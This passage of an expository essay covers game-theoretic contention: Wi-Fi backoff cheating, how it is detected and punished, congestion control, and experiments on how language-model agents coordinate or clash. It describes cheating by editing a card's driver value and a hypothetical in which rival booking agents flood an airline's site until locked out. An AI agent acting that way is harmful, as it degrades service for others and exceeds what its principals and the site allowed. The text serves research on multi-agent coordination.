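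An Ethernet station also listens before it sends and stays silent while the cable is busy. Under this convention of possession, the station already sending keeps the cable until its message ends, so random waiting is needed only to settle which station sends next.

The doubling rule can accidentally favour the last winner. Suppose A and B collide, and A draws the shorter wait and sends. A has another message ready, and it collides with B's retry. A draws from two slots because this is its new message's first collision. B draws from four because its message has now collided twice. A goes first five times in eight, B goes first once in eight, and they collide again in the remaining quarter of cases. Modern wired networks mostly avoid the problem by giving each computer its own cable to a switch.

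A radio can't easily detect a collision while it is transmitting, because its own signal drowns out the others. Wi-Fi stations therefore wait a random time before their first attempt as well:

1. A station with data to send draws a random whole number between 0 and a limit called its contention window. On many cards the limit starts at 15, which gives 16 possible slots.
2. Once the channel has been quiet for a short fixed period, the station counts down by one for each further quiet slot.
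3. If another station starts sending, the first one freezes its count and resumes when the channel is quiet again.
4. When the count reaches zero, the station transmits.
5. If the receiver doesn't acknowledge the message, the station assumes a collision, roughly doubles its window, up to a maximum that is often 1,023, and draws again. After a success, the window returns to its starting value.

Freezing the count lets a station keep its progress. If A draws 3 and B draws 9, A sends first. B then has 6 slots left while A draws again from all 16 values, so B goes first in the next round 56% of the time.

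### Two stations and sixteen slots

Suppose A and B each draw a slot from 0 to 15 at random. They pick the same slot one time in 16 and collide. Otherwise the lower number wins, so each goes first 46.9% of the time. The table shows what happens in one round if they choose their slots in other ways.

| A's draw | B's draw | A goes first | B goes first | Collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 slots | 16 slots | 46.9% | 46.9% | 6.25% |
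| 8 slots | 16 slots | 71.9% | 21.9% | 6.25% |
| Always slot 0 | 16 slots | 93.75% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 8 slots | 8 slots | 43.75% | 43.75% | 12.5% |
| Always slot 0 | Always slot 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If only one station cheats, it wins turns its rival would have had, without causing any more collisions in that round. If both cheat a little, neither gains an advantage and collisions double. If both always pick slot 0, neither gets through.

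This is the game of chicken again, provided that a failed transmission wastes something of value, such as battery power. Always picking slot 0 is holding firm, and drawing from all 16 slots is yielding. Against a rival that always picks slot 0, a station that yields never wins, but it wastes power in only one round in 16, whereas it would waste power in every round if it also held firm.

The mixed equilibrium is very wasteful because a failed attempt loses a station little. Suppose it loses a tenth of what a successful attempt gains, and these two ways of drawing are the only options. In equilibrium, each station picks slot 0 five times in six, and about 71% of rounds end in a collision. Stations that follow the standard collide far less because neither is playing its best reply to the other.

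### What happens when stations cheat

Kyasanur and Vaidya (2004), in *Selfish MAC Layer Misbehavior in Wireless Networks*, simulated a busy network in which eight stations sent to one receiver. When one station cheated by drawing its waits from only the lowest quarter of the normal range, the throughput of the other seven (the amount of data they got through) fell by as much as 50%.

Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues modeled several cheaters sharing a channel in *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks* (2005). Each cheater chooses a window, keeps it fixed instead of doubling it after a collision, and cares only about its own throughput. As long as no cheater transmits all the time, any one of them can get more data through by shrinking its window. In every Nash equilibrium, therefore, at least one cheater uses the smallest window and transmits all the time. If exactly one does, it takes the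 whole channel, and if two or more do, nobody gets anything through.

Unlike in ordinary chicken, both sides standing firm is an equilibrium here, because Čagalj and colleagues leave out the energy used in transmitting. A station whose rival never stops transmitting gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to back off. The researchers think the collapse is the more likely outcome, since every cheater wants most of the channel. If cheaters cared even slightly about the energy each attempt uses, all but one would have a reason to stop, though this wouldn't determine which one should continue.

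The cheaters would do much better if they all used a moderate window. In a simulation of 20 stations, ten of them cheating, the cheaters' combined throughput was highest when they all used a window of about 30. But this is not an equilibrium of the one-off game, because each cheater could gain by using a smaller window.

### Catching and punishing cheaters

An honest station sometimes draws a short wait, so a single quick transmission does not prove cheating. A listener has to either watch long enough to tell luck from cheating or make the draws easier to check.

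Kyasanur and Vaidya proposed having the receiver draw the sender's random wait. The receiver tells the sender how many slots to wait before its next message, then counts the quiet slots that pass. Suppose it assigns 20 slots and the sender waits only 8. The receiver expects at least 90% of the assigned wait, or 18 slots, so it adds the shortfall of 10, plus an extra penalty, to the next wait. If the sender's waits over its last five messages fall more than 20 slots short in total, the receiver classes it as a cheat and can refuse its messages.

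In their simulations, this held cheaters to roughly a fair share unless they skipped nearly the whole wait, in which case the receiver usually identified them. A subtler cheater shortened its waits a little more after each unpunished message and halved its cheating after each penalty. It usually escaped identification but gained only a little throughput.

The receiver can also wrongly accuse an honest sender of cheating. If the receiver hears a distant transmission that the sender can't hear, it stops counting quiet slots while the sender keeps counting, so the sender seems to transmit too early. Two animals that each think they own the same territory have a similar problem. False accusations were close to zero without this background traffic but rose when there was traffic on both sides of the receiver.

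Raya, Hubaux and Aad (2004), in *DOMINO*, objected that this scheme would require changing the Wi-Fi standard, and that a dishonest receiver could assign short waits to favored senders. Their detector, DOMINO, is software for the access point, the base station that connects users in a café or airport to the internet. It monitors devices' traffic, so the devices don't need to be modified.

One of DOMINO's tests checks the longest wait a station uses. An honest station drawing from 16 slots has one chance in 1,024 of drawing ten numbers in a row below 8. A cheater can beat this test by occasionally waiting longer, so DOMINO also compares each station's average wait with the access point's own. In simulations, it flagged a station whose average fell below 90% of the expected figure, but classed it as a cheater only after repeated flags. Good behaviour in a later period reduced the number of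 flags.

Raya and colleagues also showed that cheating takes little skill. They used two laptops with ordinary wireless cards and changed the contention window on one by altering a value in the card's driver, the software that controls it. They tried limits of 7, 3, 1 and 0 in place of the normal 15. The more the cheater shortened its window, the more data it got through and the less the honest laptop did. Each collision also slowed the honest laptop further by making it double its own window.

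Detection only helps if somebody can impose a penalty. A hotspot operator can charge the cheater more, slow its connection or cut it off. Čagalj and colleagues considered a network with no operator, in which the cheaters punish one another by jamming. Because only one station at a time can use the channel, the others can spoil a particular cheater's messages without harming anyone else's. The length of the punishment cancels the gain:

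jamming time = (cheater's throughput ÷ punisher's throughput − 1) × observation time.

If, over 20 seconds, a station gets three times as much data through as the station watching it, the watcher jams it for the next 40 seconds, so that both have sent the same amount over the full minute. With this threat in place, a single cheater in the simulation did best with a backoff window of 30, the same as the other stations.

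Punishment raised everyone's throughput once the offender responded to it. In one run, nine cheaters used a contention window of 30 and the tenth used 10.

| Throughput in bytes per second | Offender keeps its short window and gets jammed | Offender lengthens its window when jammed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The offender | 7,650 | 11,577 |
| The other nine cheaters, each | 7,826 | 11,448 |
| The ten honest stations, each | 1,286 | 2,318 |

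The cheaters cooperated with one another, but each still got about five times as much data through as an honest station. Čagalj and colleagues expected honest users to start cheating too, after which the rule would cover everyone. The scheme needs stations that can all hear one another and can't fake their identities. Deliberate jamming is also illegal in many countries, including the United States.

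A third approach is to design a protocol that selfish users would choose to follow. Amos Fiat and colleagues designed one in 2007 for users who each want to send a single message quickly, but it works only if failed attempts cost nothing. George Christodoulou, Katrina Ligett and Evangelia Pyrga dealt with costly attempts in 2010, in *Contention Resolution under Selfishness*. Their main protocol requires every user to learn after each slot how many users tried to transmit, whereas ordinary Wi-Fi stations learn only whether their own message arrived. With n users and a cost c per attempt, each user's expected total cost grows roughly as n + c log n, and what a user could gain by deviating approaches zero as n grows.

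### Why most devices comply

Most people never see their device's contention window, which the manufacturer sets in the card's firmware and driver. Manufacturers have reason to follow the standard, because customers want devices that work with other companies' equipment and industry certification tests for that. Radio regulations also impose some requirements. Even so, when Giuseppe Bianchi and colleagues measured commercial Wi-Fi cards in 2007, they found that some didn't follow the standard's backoff rules.

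An ordinary user also gains little from cheating. Cheating helps only when the channel is crowded, and Raya and colleagues cite a study in which a single user accounted for the peak traffic 80% of the time. Most data travels from the access point to the user, and shortening the backoff window on a laptop doesn't change how soon the access point sends. Their simulated cheaters also gained less when using TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, because TCP limits its own sending rate.

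Wi-Fi also gives some traffic priority by design. Under the usual settings of its quality-of-service extension, voice traffic picks its random wait from 4 slots instead of 16, so a voice message goes before an ordinary one about 84% of the time in a single round, not counting its other advantages. Calls need priority because delays disrupt them, but software could label a download as voice. Čagalj and colleagues predicted that this extension would make cheating easier.

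Large companies have more to gain and can change the rules for millions of connections at once. They can do this, for example, through congestion control, the part of internet software that sets how fast a device sends data. When too much data arrives at a link, the router drops some of it. CUBIC, the default method on most computers, responds to a loss by cutting its sending rate by about 30% and then speeding up again. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which instead bases its sending rate on an estimate of the path's capacity. Its first version largely ignored losses.

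Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single BBR connection could take about 40% of a link shared with as many as 16 connections using CUBIC or an older method. An equal share would have been about 6%. Google had sound engineering reasons for BBR, and its later versions respond more to losses, so this wasn't cheating in the sense of shortening a backoff. But the effect on the other connections was similar, because they kept slowing down when the BBR connection didn't.

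Ayush Mishra and colleagues concluded in 2022 that BBR's advantage shrinks as more connections adopt it, and that the internet would probably settle into a mixture in which neither kind of connection gains by switching. This is the population version of the mixed equilibrium. Unlike two stations that always pick slot 0, two BBR connections can share a link reasonably well, so the network wouldn't collapse if every connection used BBR.

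### Learning to use a meaningless signal

Random waiting never eliminates collisions. Cigler and Faltings link the stations' choices with a signal unrelated to the contest. It could be a shared clock, a radio broadcast or the decimals of a share price, as long as every station sees the same value and the value keeps changing.

Their simplest game has two stations and one channel. A station gets 1 for transmitting alone, 0 for staying quiet, and −c for a collision. If c is 1, each station transmits half the time in the mixed equilibrium. A quarter of slots end in a collision, another quarter stay empty, and both stations average 0, which is no better than never transmitting.

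With a signal, each station keeps a table that lists what to do for each value. It follows these steps:

1. At first, it plans to transmit on a randomly chosen channel for every value.
2. If it transmits and succeeds, it keeps that entry.
3. If it collides, it changes the entry to "stay quiet" with a fixed probability, and otherwise leaves it alone.
4. If its entry is "stay quiet", it listens to a random channel. If the channel is free, it plans to transmit there the next time the value appears.

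Suppose two stations collide when the signal is 7, and each gives up with probability 1/2. Half the time exactly one gives up, and the other owns the value 7 from then on. Otherwise they either collide again or both go quiet, detect that the channel is free and return. The stations still break the tie by separate random choices, but they need to do so only once for each value, because possession settles every later contest.

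Cigler and Faltings prove that the stations reach an efficient correlated equilibrium, with no collisions and no idle channels. The expected time to get there is polynomial in the number of channels and signal values and grows only with the logarithm of the number of stations. After that, every slot carries a message, compared with at most about 37% of slots under ALOHA with many stations. Each station also has reason to obey the table, because transmitting when the signal shows a value it doesn't own would give it a payoff of −c instead of 0.

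The result is fair only if the signal can take enough values. With one value, a single station wins the channel for good. With more, the stations win different values, and their luck evens out. Cigler and Faltings measure this with Jain's index, which is 1 when all shares are equal and 1/N when one of N stations has everything. For C channels and K values it is

CK / (CK + N − C).

The following table applies the formula to ten stations sharing one channel.

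| Signal values | Jain's index | Chance that a given station owns no value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.003% |

A station that owns no value will lose every contest as long as the others keep their tables, like Grafen's bird without a territory. More values make this less likely, but they take longer to learn. In simulations, the learning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of values. Shares were more equal when stations that already owned many values gave up more readily after a collision.

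Newcomers also cause problems. A polite newcomer that knows there are already N stations tries for only one in every N values. It collides on all of them and may give some up, while each established station has to defend only a small part of what it owns, so the newcomer tends to end up with less than the others. A greedy newcomer tries for every value at once and disrupts all the stations.

According to Cigler and Faltings, Wang and colleagues implemented the method in a real wireless network in 2011, using the data already being transmitted as the common signal. They got two to three times the throughput of random-access protocols such as ALOHA. Those protocols are weak baselines, so the result doesn't show the same gain over modern Wi-Fi, in which stations listen before they send.

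All of this assumes that stations follow the learning rule. A station that never gives up after a collision will eventually own every signal value, because the others sometimes give up and are then better off staying quiet. Cigler and Faltings acknowledge the problem and suggest requiring enough energy or a high enough fee to use the channel that a rational station is indifferent between using it and yielding.

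Payment can use up the benefit, though. In his doctoral thesis, Cigler (2013) calculated the ratio of the highest total payoff any arrangement could achieve to what a convention gives identical agents on average. For the Bourgeois convention, this ratio is infinite, so the agents expect to gain nothing. Presumably they spend as much on becoming the first owner as ownership is worth, like Myerson's two people arguing over a $20 bill. A market convention reduces the conflict and lowers the ratio.

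Danassis and Faltings, in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, instead propose a convention of courtesy for self-interested agents. They report that it leads quickly to efficient and fair allocations, and prove that it is close to an equilibrium at every stage, so an agent could gain at most a small amount by abandoning it. A gain that small is not worth pursuing if changing a device's software takes effort, but it is if the device can rewrite its own strategy effortlessly.

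## Experiments in which copies of an AI model must take different roles

Two Wi-Fi cards of the same make can avoid interfering with each other because each waits for its own random time. Two agents that run the same language model may differ even less. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which word it picks. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so two copies with identical instructions should give nearly identical answers. At higher temperatures their answers vary, but both copies still draw from the same probabilities. In a contest, such copies will tend to either both hold firm or both yield.

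Most experiments on this problem give the copies a shared goal, so neither loses anything by letting the other go first. These experiments test whether copies can settle who does what, but not whether the copy with the worse role would accept that role. A few studies give each copy its own score, which tempts each to hold out for the better role.

### Copies match too well

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a letter or a city. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward if another player of the same kind gave the same answer, and a third earned it if the two answers differed. Both players in a pair always got the same payoff.

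When players were rewarded for matching, copies of a model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When players were rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

In theory, giving different answers is much easier than matching. Two players who each pick at random from n answers differ with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 96% for the 26 letters of the alphabet. A 27% chance of matching is equivalent to picking at random from fewer than four answers. In their written reasoning, the models often had the right idea of picking something obscure, but two copies that both look for an obscure answer can easily find the same one.

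Copies differed slightly more often when instructed to write out a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature also helped slightly, but it made copies worse at matching when matching was rewarded, and people were still better at differing even at extreme settings. Pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies in every task. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on its choices.

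Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models on one-shot games without communication. They told each copy that its counterpart ran the same model and asked it to maximize its own reward. They scored each pair's combined payoff on a scale where 1 is the best possible total, −1 the worst, and 0 the total in the least rewarding Nash equilibrium that treats the players alike. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial. The other 11 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

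The open-weight models did worst at anti-coordination, a game in which both players gain by choosing different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, so their copies must have picked the same action most of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and Gemini 3.5 Flash also did well. Size made no consistent difference among the open-weight models. The commercial models also ran on different systems and for a different number of trials, so the cause of their advantage is unclear.

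Copies in identical positions can't earn these high scores. If two copies choose between two actions with the same probabilities, they differ at most half the time, which is the rate the equilibrium gives. Copies that do better must be responding to something that differs between them. The commercial models most likely used their player numbers, since the procedure sets the copies up as Player 1 and Player 2, although Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie.

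### Five philosophers and five forks

Copies often have to share something they need repeatedly, such as a file or a tool. Computer scientists have studied this kind of sharing since the 1960s through a puzzle called the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they all wait for ever for the other fork, which is called a deadlock.

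In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the five seats to copies of one model, which acted at the same time. Every copy was instructed to maximize the group's meals and share them fairly. Without communication, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose randomly among the legal moves deadlocked in only 13%.

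They then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst.

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step, whole table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% | 0.14 |
| A record of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 |
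| Instruction to wait a turn or two at times before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
| Odd-even rule | 0% | 0.73 |

Each row is based on 20 or 30 runs, and no deadlocks in 20 runs is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%.

Under the odd-even rule, even-numbered philosophers reach for their right fork first and odd-numbered ones for their left. Philosophers 0 and 1 therefore both reach first for the fork between them. Whoever misses it waits empty-handed, leaving their other fork free for the next neighbour, so the philosophers never end up all waiting for one another in a circle. The instruction to wait is a loose version of the randomized backoff that Wi-Fi uses. The instruction worked even though the copies had no random-number generator, presumably because ordinary sampling made their waits differ enough, but it produced fewer than half as many meals as the odd-even rule.

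One round of messages probably failed because all five copies announced similar plans and then revised them in similar ways. With three rounds, some difference between them had time to appear and spread. The copies did what they had announced 76% of the time, which is less surprising for a team than it would be for rivals.

The odd-even rule produced the most meals but shared them least equally. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 means equal meals and 0.2 means that one philosopher eats everything. Every run produced 22 meals and the same score. When two philosophers reached for the same fork, the software always gave it to the lower-numbered one, so the same seats probably went hungry every time. That is acceptable to a team that counts only total meals, but a philosopher in one of those seats that cared only about its own meals would be close to Grafen's desperado.

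Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules around the model, not the model's ability, decide the outcome. Their results support the claim about rules better than the claim about ability, because they tried the remedies on only one model, and with no remedy the five models ranged from 25% to 90%.

### A label and a way to read it

The odd-even rule relies on a difference between the copies, their seat numbers, and an instruction for using it. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, separated the difference from the instruction. Two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, within ten steps. At each step, both chose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. In the version they call competitive, a copy got its target only if the other chose a different one. The name is misleading because the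 two copies completed the task or failed together.

| Label in the instructions | Method for dividing the targets | Competitive episodes completed at temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 0% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | No | 0% |
| None | Yes | 0.7% |
| "A0" and "A1" | Yes | 92.7% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | Yes | 100% |

The method has each copy work out whether a target needs one agent or both. If the target needs only one, the copy puts the targets in a natural order, such as list order, and takes the share that goes with its role. The rows with no method cover only the table-top version, while the other rows also cover two similar tasks.

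Without the method, the labels made no difference. Both copies saw the same balls and chose the one that stood out. After colliding, they changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one copy the Leader doesn't tell either copy which ball the Leader should choose. A difference between two sides can settle a contest only if both know which option it assigns to each. Participants in a study by Duffy and colleagues had the same problem when they saw @ or # instead of the X or Y that others saw.

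The method alone was just as useless at temperature 0, since identical copies that divide the balls in the same way also take the same share. More randomness helped only slightly. With identical descriptions and a temperature of 1.0, the copies completed 11% of episodes. Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on what randomness can do. Two agents that draw from the same probabilities over eight balls pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. If they never collide, six balls remain, then four, then two, so their chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is at most

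7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

The copies did better when each was asked to predict its partner's choice and then respond to it, completing 73% of competitive episodes at the standard temperature of 0.7. But their predictions were right only about 30% of the time. When a copy predicts its partner's move and steps aside, its partner is doing the same, which can make the prediction wrong. Over 90% of predictions were right when both copies had to choose the same ball, but they hardly needed to predict in that case.

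Yuan and colleagues also tested a technique from Hayler and colleagues, under which an agent rejects any action that rests on an arbitrary convention. It completed 57% of competitive episodes. The technique rules out the kind of convention that would settle the contest, such as "the Leader takes the first ball". That rule is arbitrary because it could just as well be "the Follower takes the first ball", in the same way that anti-Bourgeois reverses Bourgeois.

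Copies of a model do badly when they must take different balls. A label with a known meaning turns this into a matching task, which they are very good at, because they can take different balls by reading the label in the same way. The difficulty is getting them to notice the label and use it.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tests copies of a model that have a usable label from the start. It places them in rings of 3, 5 or 11 and asks each to choose one of two colours so as to differ from its neighbours. In an odd ring at least one pair must clash, so the shared aim is to reduce the clashes to one pair. If every agent starts with the same colour and switches to avoid its neighbours, they all clash again in the other colour, and so on indefinitely.

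GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, stayed in this loop. On a scale where 100 means the best possible colouring throughout and 0 means no improvement, it scored between 1 and 4. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored between 58 and 73, which was only slightly better than choosing colours at random in the two smaller rings but clearly better in the ring of 11. Its notes between turns show that the agents escaped the loop when they began to wait a turn before switching, in case a neighbour moved first. A simple program that updated its colour with a fixed 30% probability scored 75 to 83. Each figure comes from five runs of 15 steps.

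Every agent's instructions included its own identification number and those of its neighbours. Parsaee and colleagues describe only GPT-5.1 as using these numbers, in a small side test on the ring of three. It proposed that when everyone keeps clashing, the agent with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. In another side test, they gave o3's notes to o3-mini, which had always failed on the ring of three. It then escaped the loop in two of three trials, so here too a model could follow a rule it had not found itself.

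### Dice that everyone can see

Copies with no label to tell them apart can create one by chance. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, studied small neural networks that learn by trial and error, not language models. Two agents with the same network each choose one of two actions, and both get a reward only if the actions differ. A 1980 result by Dana Angluin rules out any solution in which identical agents follow a fixed procedure without randomness.

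Conventional versions of the shared network succeeded about half the time, no better than random choice. Patil and colleagues then had each agent draw a random number at every step and show it to the other. The network used the numbers to rank the agents, and each agent attended only to those ranked above it. With this change, the pair succeeded every time.

The agents' separate random numbers become a correlating device once both agents can see them. Patil and colleagues prove that identical players can solve the game exactly as often as they can agree on an order from the numbers. If each of two players draws ten random bits, they tie once in 1,024 draws on average. In a simulated battle, agents with ordinary random noise inside the network in place of the ranking never won.

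The agents' solution did not always transfer to new cases. Agents trained with two players and three actions failed when a third player joined. The method also relies on every agent reporting its number truthfully, and these agents had no reason to lie because they shared a reward.

### Conventions that copies develop themselves

In all these experiments the researchers either supplied the rule or hoped that the model would find one within a few steps. Populations of copies can also develop conventions over many meetings. Ashery and colleagues (2025) had language models meet in pairs and try to choose the same word. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that these meetings led whole populations to settle on one word, although each agent saw only its own encounters. The populations also favoured some words over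 others, even when single agents had no preference.

Flint and colleagues tested this further with four models: QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. They gained points if their words matched and lost a smaller number if they didn't. In groups of 24, meetings could strengthen or reverse the preference that single agents had, or create one where there had been none. When the words were "her" and "his", groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B tended to settle on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

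The outcome also became more predictable as groups grew. Beyond a certain size, a population that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. This took only two Llama agents for one pair of words and about 10,000 QwQ-32B agents for another. Running a language model for every choice in groups that large would be impractical, so the researchers extracted each model's probabilities and simulated the agents from those. They chose word pairs known to bring out bias, so outcomes might be less predictable with neutral options.

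According to Herrmann and Skyrms, which convention wins depends on the order in which people happen to invent them. In a large population of copies, the model itself may determine which one wins. Two such populations could each be entirely orderly and still follow opposite rules. But we can learn little from these experiments about conventions that leave one side worse off, because both agents in a pair always gained or lost together.

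### When each copy has its own score

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents decide each round whether to use a resource with room for only one or two. An agent scored a point for using it when there was room, or for staying away when there were too many users, and otherwise lost a point. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were language models. Many had instructions describing a personality, such as cautious or optimistic, so they were not exact copies.

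Larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that each use the resource with probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overload it in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31.3% with four agents and two places.

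This baseline suits an operator who wants to avoid overloads, but no agent playing for points would stick to it. With three agents and one place, if the other two each go one time in three, going wins four times in nine and staying away wins only once in nine. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent goes half the time and overloads occur in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, overloads occur in about 57% of rounds at equilibrium. The smaller models therefore did roughly as badly as selfish players who randomize independently, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson caution that the two groups of runs also differed in other ways, but the result fits their explanation that agents who reason in the same way from the same recent history tend to make the same choice.

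Players who meet repeatedly can also take turns. Mori and Johnson report that Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated two-player games, and that the models did poorly when the players preferred different meeting points. GPT-4 failed to match a partner that alternated between the two. Human pairs in Duffy and colleagues' experiment often started taking turns without being told to. GPT-4 is an old model, so these results may not hold for current ones.

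Yuan and colleagues' method also helped in a game where five agents privately harvested from a common pool that collapsed if they took too much. The pool lasted 85% of the 12 rounds on average, compared with 32% when agents predicted one another's harvests. Agents that expected others to take a lot had a reason to take a lot first. But this game didn't require different roles, because the solution was for all five agents to take the same modest share.

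Chicken requires copies to take different roles, at least when the prize can't be shared. In Sinishaw and colleagues' one-shot chicken, the open-weight models scored between −0.21 and 0.76, most of them near 0, while the two commercial models' scores stayed strongly positive. A high score may not mean that one copy held firm and the other yielded, because in Aumann's version of chicken the best total comes from both yielding, which copies can do by acting alike. Gemma 3 12B fits this pattern, with the best open-weight score in chicken and one of the worst in anti-coordination, where players gain only by choosing differently.

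Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models act differently when they know that the other player resembles them. They gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and had them play for their own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at all scores. They also ran the game of chicken with five of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B) and report that the score affected choices mostly when it was low.

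They also propose a theory in which a player who considers changing strategy expects similar players to make the same change. Exact copies should then choose the strategy that is best for both when both use it. In the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 6, two copies that each hold firm with probability p average 2 − 3p², so they do best by never holding firm. They then never fight and get 2 each, the same average as if a fair coin decided which of them holds firm.

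But this relies on someone getting the prize when both yield. If it goes unclaimed, the average is 4p − 5p², which is highest, at 0.8, when the copies hold firm 40% of the time. In DPBench, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs when the philosophers took turns to act, which should have made things easy. It failed mostly because it was too ready to wait, and spent over a third of its moves doing so.

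Yielding to anything that seems to be a copy is also easy to exploit, because an agent that merely looks like a copy and always holds firm would win every contest against agents that yield this way.

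## Would rival AI agents obey the same convention?

An AI agent has little reason to treat a rival as a copy of itself when another company built the rival and it works for someone else. Suppose two travellers each send an agent to book the last seat on a flight. Unless one agent gives up, both will flood the airline's site with requests until it locks them out. Each traveller would like a convention under which their own agent wins.

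A convention can settle such a contest only if it meets four requirements:

- **Same signal:** Both agents see the same signal.
- **Same reading:** Both take it to favour the same side.
- **No tampering:** Neither agent nor its principal can forge the signal or choose it.
- **Obedience:** The agent that has to yield does better by yielding than by fighting.

Capability alone may not be enough for rival AI agents to obey the same convention. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect agents that share a goal to coordinate better as they learn to communicate and to reason about one another. They do not expect this of agents with conflicting goals, for which greater capability can make the outcome worse.

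### Seeing the same signal and reading it alike

Suppose two agents agree that an even last digit in a share price favours A and an odd one favours B. If they check at different moments and the price has moved, the two digits are unrelated. In a quarter of contests, both agents will then think they have won, as if each had tossed its own coin. A usable signal therefore needs a fixed time or a record that both can look up.

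Agents that see the same signal can read it in opposite ways. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which both players share one score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A right guess adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 10, so removing the wall guarantees a score of 5. Using the light is better only if Alice thinks there is more than a 75% chance that Bob will read it her way.

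Gemini 3 Pro always switched the light on for a cat. In one game it noted that neither meaning was inherently better, then used the light anyway. Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that "on" naturally meant a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5 points, though two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution. More reasoning had mixed effects. With more effort, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

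When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short text of general principles for coordinating, the agents did better and consistently removed the wall. The text helped by steering them away from an arbitrary signal. Avoiding such a signal is less useful in a contest, where the only safe move is to yield and let the rival take the prize.

Training can also teach agents to respond to the same signal in opposite ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a more capable one that had learned only one country's rule would presumably make the same mistake.

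Talking helps agents coordinate when they want the same thing. According to *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), models from four families never coordinated without messages in a stag hunt, a game in which hunting pays well only if the others hunt too. With messages, they soon settled on the word "stag" as their signal, though nearly half of attempts still failed in a version with coalitions. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can let one of them announce its move, because it has no reason to lie. This would not work in a contest, where both agents would announce that they were holding firm.

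*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on high-stakes versions of standard games. In the game where each side prefers a different meeting point, two models chose the same one without communicating in 47% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses match. Sinishaw and colleagues found that even copies of the same open-weight model scored below the Nash benchmark in this game. In chicken, both models cooperated in 77% of cases, apparently because the crash looked catastrophic. This avoided most crashes but didn't settle who got the prize.

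### Different standards of fairness

Agents can also clash when each follows a reasonable standard but the standards differ. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement and illustrate it with two versions of a game in which the players earn something only if they choose the same option. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

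| | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose B | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
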